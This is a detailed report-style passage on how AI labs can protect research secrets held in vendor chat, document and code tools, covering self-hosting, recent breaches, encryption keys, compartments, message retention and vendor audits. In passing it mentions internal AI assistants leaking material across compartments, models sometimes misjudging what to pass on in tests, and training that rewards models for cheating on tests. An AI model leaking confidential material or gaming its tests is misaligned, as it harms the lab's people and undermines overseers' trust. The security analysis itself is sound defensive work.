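Labs that self-host software have to install the vendor's security updates themselves. In a hosted service, the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, often before anyone outside the company hears of it. When the vendor publishes an update for self-hosted software, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to work out what the flaw was, so labs that delay installing it may be in more danger after the fix appears than before.

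A lab that hosts its own software also has to watch for intruders. It gets complete logs, and no vendor can charge extra for them, as Microsoft did for the log that exposed the 2023 email intrusion. But its staff have to write the alerts and respond to them, including at night and on holidays.

Backups become the lab's responsibility too. Each one may contain the whole archive, and it needs as much protection as the live server.

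Some people need administrator access to the server that runs a chat or document program. They can usually read the program's database directly, including private channels, without leaving a trace in its own logs. With SaaS, these administrators work for the vendor. A lab that self-hosts can vet and monitor its own administrators, but it still has to give some employees this access.

Many companies self-host on machines they rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud company then owns the hardware that holds the decrypted text while the chat program runs, even though it has no account in the program.

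### Effects on the five access paths

Self-hosting helps most against a breach of the vendor, because the vendor no longer stores the lab's messages. An intruder at the vendor could still hide malicious code in an update, as in the SolarWinds hack, and the lab would install it on its own server.

Self-hosting reduces the risk from vendor staff but does not remove it. A support engineer can no longer open the lab's workspace, although the lab may send the vendor log files or parts of a database when something breaks. The vendor's programmers still write the software and could plant a flaw in it.

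Self-hosting mostly removes the risk that a government will force the vendor to hand over a lab's data, because the vendor doesn't have it. The government has to go to the lab, which then knows about the demand and can contest it. If the lab rents its servers, however, the government may be able to go to the cloud company instead.

Self-hosting does not prevent theft through connected apps. A self-hosted chat server issues access tokens to apps just as Slack does, and an app's maker may store those tokens on its own servers. The lab would have to refuse outside apps or block their connections to close this path, and it would lose the assistants and bots that depend on them.

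Self-hosting increases the risk of a leak on the customer's side, because the lab becomes responsible for late updates, badly configured servers and dishonest administrators. Employees can also still lose their passwords.

Cathedral's test of Anthropic is some evidence in favor of self-hosting. Its agents failed for days to break into the lab's own software, then got in through commercial products. But installing a commercial product on one's own server is different from writing the software, and two cases show how such installations can fail.

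### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in the self-hosted version of Microsoft's SharePoint. The version that Microsoft hosts did not have these flaws.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers tried to exploit flaws in on-premises SharePoint as early as July 7. Microsoft released a security update the next day, but it only partly fixed the flaws, according to Neowin's *Hackers actively exploiting unpatched Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770*. Microsoft did not warn customers of active attacks until July 19. A customer who installed the first update immediately could therefore have remained vulnerable for more than a week.

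Without needing a password, the attackers sent the server a specially built web request that uploaded a small script, which sent back the server's machine keys. SharePoint uses these keys to check that it produced the data it receives. An attacker who has them can forge such data and may be able to get back in after the customer installs the update, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

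Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. Linen Typhoon has focused on stealing intellectual property since 2012, so it is the kind of attacker an AI lab has most reason to fear. A third group, which Microsoft linked to China with moderate confidence, used the same flaws to spread ransomware.

Eye Security, a Dutch firm that scanned the internet for affected servers, raised its estimate of victims from about 60 to about 400 within days, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Government organizations accounted for 30 percent of the infections (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*). The US Department of Energy told Cybersecurity Dive that the hack had affected the agency that manages the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed that hackers had breached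 it too, but said it had no evidence that they took data.

S&P Global reports that Eye Security scanned 23,000 servers, so it found about 1.7 percent of them compromised. A scan can miss intruders who removed their traces, so the true share may be higher. Even 1.7 percent is a lot for a single campaign that had lasted about two weeks.

The attackers targeted servers they could reach from the internet. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advised customers to disconnect such servers if they could not turn on a particular malware check. A lab that allowed connections only from its private network would have been much harder to attack. But its remote staff would need a second login to join that network, and outside apps could no longer connect freely.

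These attacks don't show that hosted software is safer in general. In 2023, attackers used forged login tokens to open mailboxes on Microsoft's hosted email service, but the flaw did not affect organizations that ran their own mail servers. Self-hosting lowers a lab's risk from failures at the vendor but raises its risk from updates that arrive late or that its staff have not yet installed.

### Cloudflare's self-hosted tickets, wiki and code

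In November 2023 an intruder got into Cloudflare's ticket tracker, wiki and code repositories (Atlassian's Jira, Confluence and Bitbucket), which Cloudflare ran on its own server. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the intruder probably worked for a state. Cloudflare was later a victim of the Drift theft as well.

The intrusion began in October 2023, when hackers broke into Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, and stole credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare replaced thousands of them but missed four, because its staff believed nobody used them. One was an access token for Moveworks, an outside app that could connect to the Atlassian server. Another was an account for Smartsheet, a SaaS product with administrator rights in Jira. The other two gave access to the code repositories and to a separate environment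 on Amazon's cloud.

The intruder got in on November 15 with the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account. The next day the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare cancelled the stolen credentials. On November 22 the intruder used a Jira plugin to install a remote-control program on the server. Nobody could do that to Slack with a customer's administrator account, because customers can't install software on Slack's servers. A stolen administrator account can therefore be more dangerous in a self-hosted system than in a hosted one.

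Prince and colleagues counted what the intruder opened:

| Material | Total | Opened by the intruder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira tickets | 2,059,357 | 36 | 0.002% |
| Wiki pages | 194,100 | 202 | 0.1% |
| Code repositories | 11,904 | 120 | 1% |

The intruder also packed 76 of the 120 repositories into archive files. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the archives had left its network, and assumed they had.

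The shares were small more because of what the intruder wanted than because of how well Cloudflare protected the rest. The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and read tickets about bypassing two-factor authentication and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Most of the 76 repositories dealt with subjects like backups, remote access and managing Cloudflare's global network. Someone looking for training methods would have used other search terms, and 36 well-chosen tickets could reveal such a method.

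An automated alert went off on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and had removed the intruder completely by the next day. The alert came eight days after the intruder got in, compared with the two months Disney needed. Cloudflare's complete logs let it count every page the intruder had read, which customers of a breached vendor can rarely do.

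A large part of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on the clean-up until January 5. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to get into equipment at a new data center in Brazil, and Cloudflare replaced that hardware even though the manufacturers found nothing wrong with it.

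The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Prince and colleagues stress that the intruder did not reach customers' data or the company's network, and add that Cloudflare does not consider its source code especially valuable. A similar loss would be more serious for an AI lab, because its code and tickets may contain the methods it most wants to protect.

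Cloudflare blamed its own failure to replace the credentials, not the vendors. But it still depended on vendors despite self-hosting, since the intruder got the credentials from Okta, its login provider, and two of them belonged to connected apps. A lab that self-hosts its documents but uses Okta for logins would have the same dependence.

### Which products a lab can still host itself

A lab that wanted to copy Cloudflare's arrangement today could not buy all of it. Atlassian stopped selling its older server licenses in 2021, according to heise's *Cloudy prospects*, and is now phasing out their replacement, called Data Center. Atlassian's *Data Center End of Life* gives the timetable for Jira and Confluence:

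- Since March 30, 2026, new customers have been unable to buy the self-hosted versions.
- Existing customers can buy new subscriptions until March 30, 2028.
- On March 28, 2029, the software becomes read-only, and Atlassian stops issuing security fixes.

Atlassian may extend maintenance for some customers after that date. It says it made the change partly because companies need AI features and connected data, which it offers in its cloud. It also reports that 99 percent of its customers already use the cloud or are moving to it, so the few who still want to self-host have little influence.

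Atlassian makes an exception for Bitbucket, its code-hosting product, because it accepts that customers' source code is "particularly sensitive". From early 2027, existing customers will be able to get a combined license for the self-hosted and cloud versions (Atlassian's *Bitbucket Hybrid License*). Atlassian is treating code as more sensitive than discussion of it, but for an AI lab, a wiki page that explains why a training method works could be worth more than the code that implements it.

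Code is the easiest kind of text to self-host. Microsoft's GitHub sells Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines, and GitLab offers a self-managed version. For chat, a lab could install Mattermost, which is designed for self-hosting. Outline, the document tool in Anthropic's job advertisement, also has a version that customers can run themselves, though it is unclear from the advertisement which version Anthropic uses.

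Slack, Google Workspace, Notion and Linear have no self-hosted version. To self-host, a lab that relies on them would have to change products, move years of records and persuade its staff to give up familiar tools. The staff would also lose shared channels with other companies. If they found the replacement too awkward, some would probably discuss work in personal messaging apps, where the lab cannot set permissions or see who reads what.

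### Tools the labs have built for themselves

Three labs have gone further with code and built their own systems. Meta's is the oldest. The company's *Sapling* (2022) explains that public systems for tracking changes to code could not handle a repository as large as Meta's, so its engineers extended an open-source program until it became a separate system. They were still adding features in 2025, according to Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025).

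Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had moved its main code repository to an in-house system called Scion. The company also built its own tools for reviewing code, searching it and controlling who can read it. A team of seven finished the migration in five months. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart showing that by mid-July 2026, Anthropic's review tool had almost completely replaced pull requests, the form of review that GitHub popularized.

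Anthropic said it made the change because its existing tools could not handle the volume of code changes. Its staff and AI agents merged about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. But the new design could also improve security. Git, the usual program, lets each engineer's laptop hold the repository's full history. TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026) reports that Scion does most of its work on central servers and keeps only a limited cache on a user's machine. Anthropic had also been running several hundred synchronized copies of the repository, called mirrors. With fewer complete copies, a thief has fewer places to steal the code from. The central servers become more valuable targets, though Anthropic can concentrate its defenses there.

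In March 2026, Palazzolo and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* that OpenAI was similarly working on a replacement for GitHub. According to Techzine's *OpenAI builds development platform as an alternative to GitHub*, the company started the project because a series of GitHub outages had stopped engineers from working, and staff had considered selling the result to customers.

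OpenAI (2026) confirmed in November that it had built Pando, which stores its code and works with ordinary Git programs. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *This Week in Source Control* that Pando now serves all development in OpenAI's main repository. It is unclear whether Pando is the whole project that Palazzolo and Holmes described or only part of it, since a full replacement for GitHub would also need tools for reviewing code and tracking issues. Two days after describing Pando, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, a company that makes a code-storage service and tools for reading and reviewing changes.

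These moves probably keep the labs' main code out of reach of someone who breaks into GitHub, as a criminal group did in May 2026. But the code may still be on machines that the labs don't own. Pando keeps its data in blob storage, which is bulk storage that cloud companies rent out. If OpenAI still runs everything on Azure, as it did when French-Owen worked there, its code is still on Microsoft's disks.

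No lab is publicly known to have made the same change for its chat. Meta's move from Google Chat to Slack replaced one vendor with another. In the example of the researcher's training schedule, an in-house repository protects one of five copies. Vendors still hold the other four, and each describes the idea in a form that is easier to read than the code.

AI agents have made new tools less work to build. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), one engineer designed Pando, a team of agents wrote it, and it went from design to daily use in ten weeks. A lab could probably produce a basic chat program just as fast. But a new program used by only one company gets little outside testing, and the lab would have to maintain it for years.

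Even complete self-hosting would not stop every leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas also spread through conversations and stay in people's memories, and Linwei Ding copied his files from document software that Google itself ran. However, a lab that wants to meet RAND's fourth security level has little choice but to self-host its most sensitive work, since that work has to stay offline.

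### How customer-held keys work

A lab that stays with a vendor can ask to control the encryption instead. Slack sells this as Enterprise Key Management, and other large vendors have similar products. Most of these products use two kinds of key. A data key encrypts one file or a small group of messages, and the customer's master key encrypts the data keys. The master key stays in a key service, a protected system that the customer runs or rents and sets the rules for.

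When the researcher writes her design document and a colleague reads it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor's server gets a new data key from the key service in two forms, one plain and one encrypted with the master key.
2. The server encrypts the document with the plain data key. It stores the encrypted document next to the encrypted data key, then deletes the plain one.
3. The colleague opens the document. The server checks that she has permission and asks the key service to decrypt the data key.
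4. The key service checks the lab's rules, records the request and returns the plain data key. The master key never leaves the service.
5. The server decrypts the document and sends the text to the colleague's browser.

The vendor stores the document encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with the lab's master key. Somebody who copies both still needs the master key to decrypt the data key and then the document. Using two kinds of key also saves work, because the lab can replace its master key by re-encrypting only the small data keys, not the documents.

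This arrangement protects the text well against theft of the vendor's disks, databases or backups. The lab can also block the vendor's access to the key service, and the vendor can then no longer decrypt any of the text, including old copies in its backups that the lab could not delete.

Customer-held keys do not stop a thief who has an employee's access token. The server checks whether the token is valid and has permission to read the document, and a stolen token passes. The server then requests the data key, decrypts the document and sends the thief plain text. Customer-held keys would therefore not have prevented the thefts from Disney's Slack or through Vercel's connected app. The tokens that intruders forged in the 2023 email case would also have worked, because Microsoft's servers accepted them as genuine.

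Customer-held keys also do not protect text that the vendor has already decrypted and sent elsewhere. For example, a master key for Notion's own storage would not have protected the transcripts that Fireworks kept.

The key service's log can help the lab notice a theft, but it is hard to use. A busy company makes many requests, and an entry may show only that the vendor's server requested a key, not who wanted the document. Some servers also keep an unencrypted data key in memory for a few minutes to save time, so someone can read more documents without creating new log entries.

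Customer-held keys give a lab only limited protection against a legal order to its vendor. While the key service is running, the vendor can decrypt the lab's files, and a court can order it to do so. If the lab has switched the service off, the vendor can hand over only unreadable files, and investigators have to go to the lab. But the lab can't keep the service off without locking out its own staff, and switching it off to defeat a known order could be a crime.

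The lab might learn of a secret order from an unusual burst of requests in the log, though an order for a single thread would probably blend in with normal work. If the lab rents its key service from a cloud company, a government can approach that company as well.

A support engineer abroad who can open customers' workspaces keeps that access when customers hold their own keys, unless the vendor's support tools cannot request decryption.

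### Encryption on the user's device

A lab can keep the vendor out more reliably if the researcher's own computer encrypts the document before sending it. Google offers this for some Workspace products and calls it client-side encryption. The browser gets the key from a service outside Google's control, and Google stores only the encrypted result. Before releasing a key, the service also checks a login from a provider the customer chooses. If that provider isn't Google, a stolen or forged Google token is not enough to read the document.

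The three arrangements give an outsider different results:

| What happens | Vendor holds the key | Customer holds the master key | The device encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the vendor's backups | Plain text, if the thief also gets the vendor's key | Unreadable files | Unreadable files |
| A thief steals an employee's access token | Plain text | Plain text | Unreadable files, unless the thief can also log in to the key service |
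| An intruder controls the vendor's running servers | Plain text | Plain text while the key service answers | Unreadable files, unless the intruder can change the program that encrypts them |
| A government orders the vendor to disclose | Plain text | Plain text while the key service answers | Unreadable files, with some details about them |
| Malware controls an employee's laptop | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text |

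Google's version does not encrypt the details in the fourth row, which include a document's title, its owner and the time of the last change. If the researcher had called her document "Hard problems last saves a fifth of compute", the title alone would give away the idea.

The vendor also usually supplies the program that encrypts the text. An intruder who altered that program might make it send out the text before encrypting it. This attack is harder than reading a database, and the lab has some chance of noticing it because the altered program has to run on employees' computers.

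The larger drawback is the effect on daily work. The vendor can no longer read the text to provide search or AI summaries, and connected apps can't read it either. In 2022 a lab would mainly have lost search, but by 2026 it would also lose much of the value of its AI agents, which depend on searching the company's messages and documents.

A lab could decrypt everything on its own machines and build its search index there. Its agents would work again, but the index would contain the whole archive in plain text. The lab would have to install updates, watch for intruders and protect backups, just as if it had self-hosted the documents.

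Encryption on the device therefore suits a small number of documents that few people read and no agent needs to search. One good candidate is the list of prompts that still get past a model's safeguards, since a handful of engineers use it and a colleague can ask for it by name. Encrypting a busy research channel this way would work poorly because its members and their agents need to search it.

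## Compartmentalization and short retention

Even when a research channel has to stay searchable, a lab can let fewer people read it and keep its messages for less time. Compartmentalization limits each piece of information to the people and systems that need it, and a retention limit deletes messages after a fixed time. Both reduce what an intruder finds, though neither stops a break-in. A lab can set up much of this in the software it already uses.

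### Compartments in everyday tools

The simplest compartment is a private channel or a folder shared with only a few people. Other employees can't open it, though administrators and some connected apps may be able to. A separate workspace is stronger because it has its own accounts, apps and search, so an access token stolen from the main workspace doesn't work there.

Code names hide what a project is in places that permissions don't cover, such as calendar entries and ticket titles, but only while few people know what the names stand for. OpenAI called its o1 model "Strawberry" before release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

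Because Git copies whole repositories, a lab that uses it has to give a secret project its own repository, which is awkward for a company that keeps nearly all its code in one place. Search needs limits too, since a result showing the title and two lines of a hidden document may give away the idea. Access logs let a lab notice an account that opens far more than usual, though they don't block anyone.

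In the running example, the researcher with the training schedule could restrict her Slack thread to 40 people, but she would also have to restrict the other four copies of her idea to the same people.

Conjecture, a small AI safety company, published its rules for this problem in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy restricts whole projects or repositories, even though this makes some harmless material secret, because people can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. Each secret project has a list of everyone who knows about it. Staff are supposed to share secrets in speech rather than in messages or documents when possible. This keeps the text off a vendor's servers, but a company of thousands could hardly run its research this way, and its AI agents would have no written material to work from.

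### What a shorter list of readers achieves

Suppose an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance of taking over any given employee's account in a year. If *n* accounts can open a document, the chance that the intruder gets into at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

- about 95 percent for 3,000 accounts
- about 4 percent for 40 accounts

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every account is equally at risk, that takeovers are independent, and that an intruder who gets into an account finds the document. Independence is the weakest assumption. An attacker who broke into the lab's login provider might get every account at once, in which case the short list would be no safer than the long one. A spy who knew about the project would also concentrate on its 40 members. If that raised each member's chance of a takeover to 1 percent, the chance of at least one takeover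 would be about 33 percent.

Administrators and apps can undo much of the gain. Suppose 20 administrators and ten connected apps can also open the document, and each app has a 1 percent yearly chance that someone steals its token. The total risk rises from 4 percent to about 15 percent, and most of the increase comes from the apps. A lab that trims the sharing list but lets its usual apps into the compartment has mostly addressed the smaller risk.

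Compartments limit how much a lab loses in a breach, but they don't make a breach less likely. If a lab divides 3,000 employees into 75 groups of 40 and an average of three accounts are stolen a year, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one group in a given year is still 95 percent. But those three accounts would expose about 4 percent of the lab's material instead of all of it. The real share would be higher, since many people belong to several groups.

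Conjecture did the same kind of calculation for people leaking secrets. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 21 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent.

### RAND's measures, level by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, and their experts strongly agreed. They illustrate how it becomes stricter along RAND's scale by following one request at an imaginary lab. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the recipe into Slack.

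| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's repository, which any employee can open | Secrets from every team, through any one account |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and whatever others have sent her |
| ISL3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the actual techniques; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these teams | That summary, plus her own compartment |
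| ISL4 | Two people approve the request; her copy carries a unique marker, and software restricts any document she makes from it | The same, even with full control of her compartment's servers, because other compartments use different keys |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; an office that handles requests passes hers on, and two people carry the reply to a handover point on a storage device | One compartment per operation; each of the others needs a separate break-in or recruit |

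ISL2 relies on managers' judgment. ISL3 adds code words for each compartment, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces the access lists. At ISL4 a lab may also give different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

The first two levels disrupt work very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to start noticing the constraints at ISL3 and to have to change how it operates at ISL4 and ISL5. They compare ISL3 to what defense contractors already do. But even ISL3 would be a big change for a lab used to open Slack channels, because somebody has to stop work and write a summary whenever another team has a question. At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments are allowed to work in only one compartment, which is especially hard in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

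The experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

### What the labs are known to do

OpenAI has the best-known system. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which only employees admitted to a project could learn about it. According to the summary of that report in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tents separated code, data and even conversations between teams. OpenAI had already used tents for o1 in 2024.

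The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", but said OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the specific things they needed. The first tents were apparently too large. An engineer who needed one result had to join the whole project or do without, and each person who joined for that reason made the tent less useful.

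It is unclear whether OpenAI's tents protect anything from a vendor. OpenAI relied so heavily on Slack that at least some tented conversations probably took place in private channels or separate workspaces on Slack's servers.

Anthropic has moved toward fewer and larger compartments for everyday work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew about its methods for saving computing power. Anthropic could maintain that limit alongside the open channels described earlier by keeping its most valuable methods in a small, separate workspace, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

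Less is known about the other labs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month delay for papers it considered strategic. This keeps ideas from outsiders but does not limit what colleagues can see. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Meta's team for advanced models, TBD Lab, worked in a separate space next to Mark Zuckerberg's office. A separate space helps keep people from reading over shoulders, but it does not protect Slack threads.

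Chat software itself tends to weaken secrecy. In *Apple Was the Most Secretive Company in Tech*, Di Stefano and Ma link the loosening of Apple's closed culture to its employees' use of Slack.

### Assistants that cross the walls

An internal AI assistant can move information between compartments without any employee breaking a rule. In the simplest case, the assistant has its own account with broad read access and answers every employee from everything it can read, including material that employee isn't allowed to see. A better design, like that of OpenAI's data agent, checks what the person asking may read. But other people can often read the reply too. Suppose a member of the 40-person channel asks the assistant, in a channel open to the whole company, why a training run went so well. The assistant may open the private thread, since she has permission to read it, and then post the answer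 where 3,000 people can see it. To prevent this, the software would have to check the permissions of everyone who can read the reply.

An assistant that keeps notes between conversations causes a similar problem, because a fact from a secret project can turn up weeks later in a document for another team. If a lab trains a model on its internal documents, permission checks can't reliably keep that knowledge from the model's users, because it is now part of the weights. RAND's ISL2 therefore already includes controls on using algorithmic secrets as training data.

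An assistant may also misjudge what to pass on, as all the models in the CI-Work tests sometimes did. The safest arrangement is a separate assistant for each sensitive compartment, with no shared memory. These assistants would be worse at connecting what different teams know, which is what makes assistants so useful to a lab.

### Deleting old messages

Slack and similar products let administrators set how long messages last. If OpenAI has kept everything since it joined Slack, a thief who copied the archive today would get about eight years of messages. With a 90-day limit, the thief would get messages from only about 3 percent of that period.

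The value of the stolen text would fall by much less, since recent methods are worth the most to a rival. Deletion is more useful against thieves looking for passwords and keys in old tickets, or for records of failed experiments. It also can't remove messages an intruder has already copied, so one who stayed for two months, as several did in the breaches described earlier, would collect about 150 days of messages despite the limit.

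Compartments and deletion work against different access paths:

| Access path | Compartments within a vendor's product | Deletion after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the vendor | Little help if the intruder reaches the vendor's databases | Helps, once the vendor's backups expire too |
| Theft through a connected app | Help if the app can't read the compartment | Helps, unless the app's maker kept copies |
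| Customer's side | Help most here | Helps |
| Misuse by vendor staff | Little help against staff who can open any workspace | Helps |
| Compelled disclosure | Little help | Helps, unless an order to preserve the data comes first |

Fireworks kept Notion's data despite promising not to, so a lab can't assume that deleting a message removes every copy. Deletion also prevents new employees and agents from looking up why the team abandoned an approach last year. A lab could reduce this loss by moving conclusions to a restricted archive before the chat expires, though somebody has to decide what is worth keeping.

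At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have working copies of secret data expire automatically and allow lasting copies only in designated storage. But they would write security logs to media that nobody can overwrite, so an intruder can't erase the evidence. A lab that deleted its logs on the same schedule as its chat might discover a theft and be unable to find out what the thief had read.

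### Legal duties to keep records

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant messages once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses them through carelessness, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company, or even decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

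During its dispute with the game company Epic, Google let employees choose whether to keep many of their chats, and those with history turned off disappeared after 24 hours. In March 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve relevant messages. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission rewrote their standard preservation letters to explicitly cover chat tools and disappearing messages.

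The usual answer is a legal hold, which suspends deletion for the people and subjects involved. A hold can cover a lot at a frontier lab. If authors are suing over a lab's training data, the lab will struggle to argue that its channels about that data are irrelevant. Regulation adds further duties. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping the required safety documentation for at least ten years.

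However, a lab generally doesn't have to leave a message in Slack to preserve it. It could export what it has to keep, with each message's author and timestamp, and store it offline under its lawyers' control. Nobody needs to search such an archive every day, so the lab can protect it much better than a live workspace. The lab would still have to produce relevant messages in court.

### Does secrecy slow research?

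The Manhattan Project is the standard example both for and against compartmentalization. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Physicist Richard Feynman, who led a group that ran calculations on punched-card machines at Los Alamos, later recalled that no one had at first told the young technicians what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months.

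That is a ninefold improvement, but it's one man's account from three decades later, and the technicians had also found better ways to run several problems at once. Feynman said they invented those methods because they finally understood the purpose of the work. An AI lab that hides an experiment's purpose from the engineers who run it may miss similar improvements.

If compartments slow research by 10 percent, a lab loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. Losing a six-month lead to theft sets it back six months. By this rough estimate, the compartments are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If they slow research by only 3 percent, a reduction of 6 points is enough. The estimate treats a lost lead as equal to lost progress and considers only one rival, but it supports using light compartments around everything and strict ones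 around a few very valuable methods.

Los Alamos compromised on compartmentalization. The laboratory was closed to outsiders, but Oppenheimer held a regular meeting, over Groves's objections, where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked there and gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Open discussion helped him learn more, but he was also a trusted expert whose own work required him to know a great deal, so stricter rules would have limited what he gave away without stopping him.

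### Does secrecy hide danger?

Feynman also described how compartmentalization hid a danger from the people best placed to prevent an accident, the staff of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a dangerous chain reaction in water, which slows the neutrons. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed almost by chance that they were preparing to store the uranium unsafely. The army let Feynman explain the physics to them, and the plant changed its design.

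Compartmentalization in an AI lab might keep a safety team from learning how another team trained a model. A reviewer checking whether training rewarded the model for cheating on its tests needs to see some details of the training method. A board has the same problem, since it usually learns about a project from the people who run it.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned where those limits should lie. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, claiming that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with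 an outside AI safety organization. The three had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

In an open letter, the researchers denied mishandling information and wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. But colleagues can become more cautious without knowing either, and stricter compartments would give them more rules to worry about breaking.

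*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Some information gets out anyway. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Employees can give such warnings only if they know something about the models. Strict compartmentalization would leave fewer people able to give them and make those people easier to identify.

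One reply is to give one person access to everything. Conjecture's policy let a coordinator see every secret project and settle disputes about who could join. The coordinator was also supposed to know what the company was working on and what it had chosen not to work on. But the policy gave the job to a senior leader, who was not independent of management. A safety reviewer who reported to the board would be a better check. However, that reviewer would also be the most valuable target in the company for a spy, and ISL5's ban on working across top compartments would rule out the role unless the lab made an exception.

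Another response is to protect people who report problems, as RAND's ISL2 does. SB 53, a 2025 California law, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who takes confidential material to a private safety organization.

A lab can avoid some of the conflict by setting different access limits for different material. It can restrict the exact training schedule to 40 people while sharing the results of the model's safety tests with all safety staff and the board. Only a few people should be able to read the prompts that defeat the safeguards, but the lab can share the number of such prompts and the date for fixing them more widely.

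## Vendor audits, contracts and limits on connected apps

A lab's access lists for its own staff don't restrict the vendor's engineers or suppliers. To assess them, a lab usually relies on a vendor audit, in which the customer or an outside auditor examines the vendor's security. The lab can also write conditions into the contract and restrict which apps connect to its workspace. A lab mostly learns from an audit how careful the vendor has been, but restricting apps directly reduces what an intruder can reach.

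### SOC 2 reports

American vendors usually offer customers a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The vendor chooses and pays the firm. The vendor also describes its own system, lists the security measures it claims to have (its "controls") and selects which of five subjects the auditor will examine. The five are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Blanco and Best, 2022, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an appendix to their written statement on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans). The examination generally covers the system behind a particular service, so it may leave out the rest of the company.

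In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* is a Type II report covering only one of the company's compliance software products, from May 2025 through April 2026. The auditor, Schellman, did not examine Amazon, which hosts the product. The rules allow this "carve-out" as long as the vendor describes what it assumes its supplier does. A lab reading such a report from Notion could have learned that Notion depended on suppliers, but not that one of them was keeping the lab's data.

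Schellman's staff interviewed employees, watched procedures and inspected records, using samples they chose partly by judgment. They did not attack the product themselves. They checked OneTrust's annual penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, by confirming that it had taken place and looking at a ticket for fixing a problem. They could not test whether OneTrust ran background checks on new employees, because its records showed no hires during the year.

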